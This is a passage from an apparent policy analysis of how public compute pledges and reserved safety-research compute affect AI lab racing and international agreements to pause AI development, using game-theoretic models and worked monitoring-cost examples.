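Suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a company's profits at a rate of 30% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20%, and that the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far the companies have gone beyond safety research. If both race, each company's profits grow at about 10% a year. If both keep to the speed of safety research, which is a fraction g of full speed, each gives up (1 − g) × 10 percentage points of yearly growth, so pacing can last only if the yearly risk is at least (1 − g) × 10%. A company whose rival will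 race regardless gives up (1 − g) × 30 percentage points by slowing down, so racing can last as long as the yearly risk is no higher than (1 − g) × 30%.

| Speed of safety research (g) | Pacing can last if yearly risk is at least | Racing can last if yearly risk is at most | What is stable at a 4% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 15% | Racing |
| 0.8 | 2% | 6% | Either |
| 0.9 | 1% | 3% | Pacing |

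With the risk unchanged at 4%, faster safety research moves the companies from certain racing to stable pacing, because they have less to gain by running ahead of it. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect holds in general, and their result is the best theoretical argument for reserving public compute for safety research.

In the middle row, however, the result depends on what each company expects the other to do. Both would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down if its rival will race anyway. Faster safety research makes mutual pacing possible there, but something else has to persuade the companies to choose it.

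If safety research is already far behind, the leading company keeps racing even when it could have paced from a better starting position. If the risk grows steadily as capability runs further ahead of safety, racing can remain stable even when safety research moves almost as fast as development. Nobody has measured g, the yearly risk or the effect on profits, so a government cannot use the theorem to determine which row of the table applies to it.

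Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can hide new models for a while before releasing them. Such a company can race in secret and build a lead before its rival notices, and in the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. A government that runs the computers could perhaps shorten that delay, since it would know about a large training run before the public did. But that would help only if frontier labs trained their best models on government computers, and none appears to.

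### Compute reserved for safety research

Gan's figures on racing labs are less encouraging, because the labs respond to better safety research by speeding up. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would put 61% of their compute into capability research instead of 50%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tests, the faster race cancels 26–34% of the benefit. If every lab had to devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, the chance would fall to 54%, and the labs would put all the rest into capability research.

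The two models differ on whether better safety research slows a race. In Gan's model all labs choose their pace once, so a lab cannot reward a rival for holding back, while companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see a rival's restraint and return it. Real labs can watch each other's releases but not much of what happens before them, so the actual effect is probably somewhere between the two models' predictions. In both models better safety research makes a catastrophe less likely, even if labs waste part of the gain.

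A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines whether a lab should take extra safety compute from its customers or from its capability research, and when it should use it. The best plans use more of it early, because what researchers learn early makes every later and more dangerous system safer. In the main example, customers give up 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise receive, and early safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. These results again come from an assumed scenario.

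If early work is worth more, a ten-year pledge has the drawback that its compute arrives late. The Edinburgh machine should start work in early 2028 and can't help safety research until then. Time on an existing computer would be worth more to a safety researcher than a larger amount promised for later.

Some safety research also makes models more capable. Gan tests 13 versions of how safety research might work and considers a regulator who must fix a rule without knowing which is true. In the ten versions where safety work does not advance capability, not knowing adds at most 0.28 percentage points of risk in the main tests. In the three where it does, the added risk is several points. A government may therefore gain more from finding out whether the research it funds also speeds up the labs than from estimating exactly how productive that research is.

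Reserved compute given to a frontier lab has the same weakness as a fixed grant. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate, based on rough labels for a single week, that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. If a government gave such a lab safety-only compute equal to 4% of its research total, the lab could cut its own contribution to 2% and use the freed 4% as it liked. Reserved compute adds to safety research when it goes to organizations that couldn't have bought it, such as universities and small research groups.

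Governments could also pay companies for safety work itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers a company that sells access to an AI model to other businesses, which prefer a safer model because failures cost them money. In this setting, subsidies raise both safety investment and profits at the taxpayer's expense, while audits and fines raise safety investment but cut profits and may slow AI adoption. Competition among the businesses that use the model generally increases safety investment. Such competition can improve safety when customers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, but it does little to prevent a catastrophe whose victims are not customers.

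### Who has received public compute

Britain has the clearest recent record. Isambard-AI, a public AI supercomputer in Bristol, took its first users on the full system in August 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Researchers apply for time through open calls. One call offered up to 8 million GPU hours, in projects of 50,000 to 1.4 million each, according to the UK government. UKRI's listed priorities for that call were materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI-driven research, and did not include AI safety. In another call, for 2 million hours, UKRI particularly wanted projects that served the government's five missions, which ranged from economic growth to safer streets.

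Start-ups backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund can each receive up to 1 million GPU hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That is half of what the government offered in the entire missions call.

Some of the computing time does go to safety research. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* includes a project in which Geodesic Research, working with the AI Security Institute, used Isambard-AI to study whether science fiction can make AI systems act against human interests. The institute also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping AI systems acting as their developers and users intend, which it says awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. But the computing time the fund advertised, up to £5 million of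 cloud credits, came from Amazon's cloud business, according to the UK government's launch announcement. At an assumed price of £2 an hour, £5 million would buy 2.5 million GPU hours, about what the chips at Abilene provide in a day.

The American equivalent is the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that lends researchers computers and software from government agencies and companies. The US National Science Foundation, which leads it, says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024. In 2026 the foundation set up a permanent operations centre, which makes the programme harder to abandon. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's first contributions were equivalent to about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, most of them not available all year. Meta expected to own more than 50 times that number by the end of 2024.

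Beijing's city government takes a more commercial approach, offering 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year in compute subsidies to companies that provide services based on large AI models. Governments are keenest to subsidise compute when it is expensive. But *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), which describes the Beijing scheme, models such subsidies and finds that, although they always benefit consumers, the benefit exceeds the cost only when compute and data preparation are relatively cheap.

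These programmes spend most of their compute on science and new companies, as their governments intended. They provide little evidence on whether public compute makes a frontier lab more careful, because frontier labs do not use it. Their safety projects are recent, and a useful test would be whether the large labs change how they train or check their models as a result.

### If labs doubt the pledge

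None of these models includes a promise that the government may break. In Jensen and colleagues' model, labs know the price of compute when they buy it, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies know exactly how fast safety research will advance. Some of the results could change if labs were uncertain about these things.

Suppose a government promises one lab compute at a tenth of the market price, which might be enough to make its rivals give up. The lab has to order before it knows whether the government will pay, and thinks there is a 50% chance that it will. The lab then expects to pay 55% of the market price, and behaves as if the government had offered a much smaller subsidy. Small subsidies to one lab can make a disaster more likely, while very large ones make it less likely, so a promise that would lower the risk if the lab fully believed it can raise the risk if the lab doubts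 it.

The rivals' beliefs matter as much as the favoured lab's. The favoured lab can be careful without falling behind only if its rivals have stopped competing, and they will stop only if they also believe the government will deliver the subsidy. If only the favoured lab believes this, its rivals will keep racing against a lab with more compute than they expected.

Doubt has a milder effect when the government pledges to create a new lab. Existing labs that see a 50% chance of a third competitor would probably race harder than if they expected none, but less hard than if they were certain of one, so a weak promise speeds up the race less than a firm one. The exception is a new lab that relies on the promise to borrow money and build, because the government may then find it as hard to let that lab fail as to refuse a rescue elsewhere.

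A safety programme has the opposite effect. In the example with a 4% yearly risk, suppose that a public programme would raise the speed of safety research from 0.5 to 0.8. If companies simply averaged the two speeds, which is a rough shortcut, pacing could last only if they thought the programme had at least a one-in-three chance of surviving. Below that, they would race even while the government was still paying. However, companies in this model can speed up again at any time, so a company that paces while the programme lasts can stop pacing if the government cancels it.

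Doubt about future compute may also affect which work a lab does first. A lab that might lose its compute next year has reason to use it now on models it can sell, because the revenue would help it survive the loss. Safety research that takes three years to produce results is riskier. New models may also make the lab more valuable to the government, which would make a cut less likely.

Labs have trouble keeping compute promises to their own researchers, too. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research, over the next four years, on controlling AI much more capable than people. It disbanded the team doing this research in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. The company was under pressure to release products, and nobody outside it could enforce the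 pledge.

A government has less commercial reason to take compute back from safety researchers, but it can do so just as easily if they have to reapply for each allocation. In the British science call, a project gets compute hours for six or twelve months. Even if the state committed to the machines for ten years, a safety researcher who relied on such calls could plan at most a year ahead.

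## Whether compute pledges help or hinder agreements to slow down

Safety research would have more time to catch up if AI labs slowed down together, and in 2026 people inside the labs began asking for that. A government that has promised ten years of compute may find such an agreement harder to join, because it would have to break contracts and disappoint supporters. Its rivals would also worry about the chips it already has. An agreement can stop a lab from training a better model but leave its chips in place, and a country with more chips could get ahead sooner by cheating.

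### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI research. They wrote that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the statement and in September published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab with the same access as employees, and that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but did not want to halt training. OpenAI's chief executive also called for a slowdown, according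 to Berkowitz (2026).

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an external auditor check them, and form a board committee to read the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

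In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing a law with speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wanted the United States to keep its chip export controls while seeking an understanding with China.

### How a pause runs out of time

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that agree to stop improving their models for three years, and asks how long the agreement could hold. Both countries continue their safety research, and the gap between them stays the same. But both also keep adding compute, which Gan assumes doubles every six months.

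The follower starts six months behind the leader. If it secretly resumes work, it advances through its own research and by copying the leader's methods. Copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the gap narrows, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. It needs 12 months to catch up.

Leaving out one small effect in Gan's model, the follower catches up after

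T = ln(1 + (δ + γ)G/a) / (δ + γ)

months. Here G is the gap in capability, 0.0585 on a scale that runs from 0 at the start of the period in Gan's model of racing labs to 1 at its end. The share of the gap that copying closes each month is δ, or 0.106. The speed of the follower's own research when it breaks the agreement is a, which is 0.00162 on the first day of the pause, and γ is the monthly growth rate of that speed, 0.058.

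Gan assumes that four times the compute doubles the speed of research, so *a* doubles with each year of the pause. The formula gives the leader 11.8 months to respond to a breakout on the first day, 8.4 after one year and 5.5 after two. Gan's full calculation gives 12, 8.6 and 5.7. After two years, the follower is no closer to the leader than when the pause began, but the leader has less than half as long to respond.

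The leader can respond by restarting its own research, if it discovers the breakout in time. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both hold back and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if its rival never responds, and the rival then gets 0.6. Because 1.0 is better than 0.6, the threat to restart is believable. If p is the chance that the leader finds out in time, the follower has no reason to cheat as long as

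2.5 ≥ 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p),

which means that p has to be at least 32%.

Inspectors who have 12 months to find a breakout can work more slowly than inspectors who have six. As the time shrinks, the two countries have to pay for more monitoring to keep the chance of finding a breakout at 32%. Neither will pay more than 1.5, which is how much more each gains when both hold back than when they race.

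| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Gain over racing after that cost | The same gain if monitoring costs half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 | 0.60 |

The gain disappears at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but both countries would rather race than pay them. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. By then the three-year pause is so close to ending that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower caught up. If it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot begin.

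A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating a bad bet, but a follower that cheated would still succeed about two times in three. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring that either country would pay for raises the chance of discovery only to about half. A government that considers a successful breakout intolerable may therefore refuse an agreement even if cheating on it would be a bad bet.

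### What a longer build-up changes

Of the factors Gan varies, compute growth and the price of monitoring affect the length of the agreement most. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation can last only until month 10.9. If two governments keep expanding their compute during a pause, they use up the time that makes it safe to continue the pause.

A follower with more compute is also harder to hold to an agreement from the start. Gan considers a follower six months behind that has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research. It would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring (12 ÷ 4.4). Neither country would pay for that much at the original price, so the agreement could not start, but at half the price it could. Even a follower with half the leader's compute would catch up in 6 months, slightly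 too fast for an agreement to start at the original price.

Pledges by the side that is behind make an agreement harder, including in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where states are most likely to race when they are nearly level. Most public pledges are too small to have much effect. A pledge could matter more if the state starts with little compute or pays for most of its industry's expansion.

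A secure supply of compute could help a country respond if its rival breaks an agreement. In Gan's model, cooperation can last until month 18.9, but only until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart after discovering a breakout, and month 10.9 if it needs two. A government with machines ready to use could restart quickly, so its rival would have less to gain by cheating. But the same machines would also help that government cheat. When Gan assumes that the leader's own breakout becomes easier as compute grows, and that a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4.

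### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the argument and calls the dates conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The inputs for how much countries value winning or surviving are not based on evidence. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project. Fitting the model to these figures requires assuming that the follower's own research is as slow as if it had only 1.7% of the leader's compute, which seems low if the follower is China.

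The model also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In Gan's example, a follower that broke out on the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced AI first. A breakout is tempting only if the follower can use its temporary lead for something valuable, such as attacking foreign networks.

The dates change again if a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, as in the scenario behind the model. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible until six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Cooperation can last only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is only 28%, holding back is worth so little that the agreement ends almost at once. Gan also leaves out the risk that inspectors learn military secrets, which could matter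 more to governments than the inspectors' salaries.

It is more certain that compute affects how long catching up takes than that any of the dates are right. As long as more compute speeds up research and the countries keep adding it, a secret programme that starts later will take less time to catch up.

### Promising to hold back

A government that cannot keep its promise to build a supercomputer will struggle to convince a rival that it would honor an agreement to slow down. Both commitments have to last through changes of ministers and times when breaking them looks attractive. The laws, contracts and independent bodies that make a compute pledge believable might therefore make an agreement to slow down more believable too.

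Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Rivals who doubted this might attack before the AI was ready. Patell and Guest discuss costly signals, which place a burden on a government that shows its intentions or changes its incentives, and "foreclosure guarantees", which make the feared action difficult or impossible.

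Spending money up front is a poor signal of restraint. A government that planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more than a peaceful one from reassuring them, so it would spend the money too. A public promise is a little better, because breaking it damages the government's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country made overwhelmingly powerful by AI might not care about its reputation.

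Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a government can recover by keeping its word, such as assets that it deposits and loses if it cheats. Suppose that each country in Gan's example deposits assets worth 0.35, an invented figure, and loses them after any breakout, even a successful one. Cheating is then worth 0.65 if the rival responds in time and 2.85 if it does not, so a 16% chance of discovery is enough to deter it. The countries need less than half as much monitoring, and their agreement could last about as long as if monitoring cost half as much. Chips would be a bad deposit because they lose value quickly.

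A deposit that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. The country's leaders may also change, which is the same problem that elections create for compute pledges. A state whose supercomputer budget survives a change of government has at least shown that one government can bind the next.

Committing a government to build compute is different from committing it to stop. A supplier contract with a large cancellation penalty makes a compute pledge more believable, but it also makes a later cap more expensive. Similarly, Germany's navy laws were harder to give up in negotiations than America's half-built warships.

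### Compute commitments that could support an agreement

Governments can start by declaring the data centres they pay for. Under the AI Futures Project's plan for a pause from 2035 to 2040, which Gan uses as an example, the United States and China would declare their compute, inspectors would count chips, and labs would train models only in audited data centres. Public programmes are convenient for practising this, because the government already knows where the machines are and what it paid for them. But rivals will worry mainly about undeclared sites. Patell and Guest note that ruling out secret data centres might require a government to track large amounts of compute across the country.

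The EU could write inspection rights into the hosting agreements for its gigafactories before anyone signs, since these rights are easier to obtain while a company still needs its grant. If inspection rights made monitoring cheaper, they would extend an agreement, as in Gan's half-price example.

A cap on compute would limit its growth directly. On Gan's figures, if the follower's compute stopped growing when the pause began, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up whenever it broke out. If the leader's compute stopped growing too, the countries could afford enough monitoring for the whole pause. A cap on spending would not stop compute from growing, because chips improve. At the rate assumed in Britain's AI plan, a country that replaced its chips on a fixed budget would gain about 50% more compute a year, far slower than Gan's fourfold growth. A compute cap would also have to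 cover private data centres, and it might push building into smaller sites that it did not count, much as the naval powers turned to cruisers after the Washington treaty.

Export controls slow the growth of a rival's compute without its consent. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving the rate at which it copies the leader's methods lengthens that time to 14.9. On those figures, a government that wants time to respond may gain more from protecting its labs' secrets than from restricting chips. Better security is also less likely to make the rival think it faces a blockade.

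Governments could also promise to match each other's safety research and let inspectors check it. In Gan's example, this makes holding back safer and therefore more valuable, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. Public compute reserved for safety researchers is one of the few existing commitments a government could offer in such an agreement without giving anything up.

A guarantee built into the hardware would be stronger. Researchers have proposed chips that enforce limits on what their owners can do with them, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may need several more years. A government could promise now to buy such chips when it next replaces its machines, if the chips work by then.

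The remaining possibility is a clause that suspends building if a rival also stops, similar to Churchill's 1912 offer to skip a year of battleships if Germany did. Katzke and Futerman suggest this kind of conditional promise as a way to build trust. In Gan's example, such a promise raises the rival's payoff from 0.6 to 2.5 if it holds back, compared with 1.0 if it races.

The clause would need supplier contracts that let the government suspend orders cheaply if the rival stops and charge it the full penalty for suspending them otherwise. An outside body should decide whether the rival has stopped, because a minister who wanted to save money would be tempted to say it had. The clause would also have to cover private construction, because otherwise the government would be offering to suspend only a tiny part of its country's compute.

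A clause promising to suspend data centres helps only if both sides would rather stop together than race, which Roussel and colleagues call a world of trust. It does nothing if the country that is behind sees the leader's pause as its best chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, so promising to share the benefits of advanced AI might do more to persuade that country than promising to suspend a few data centres.
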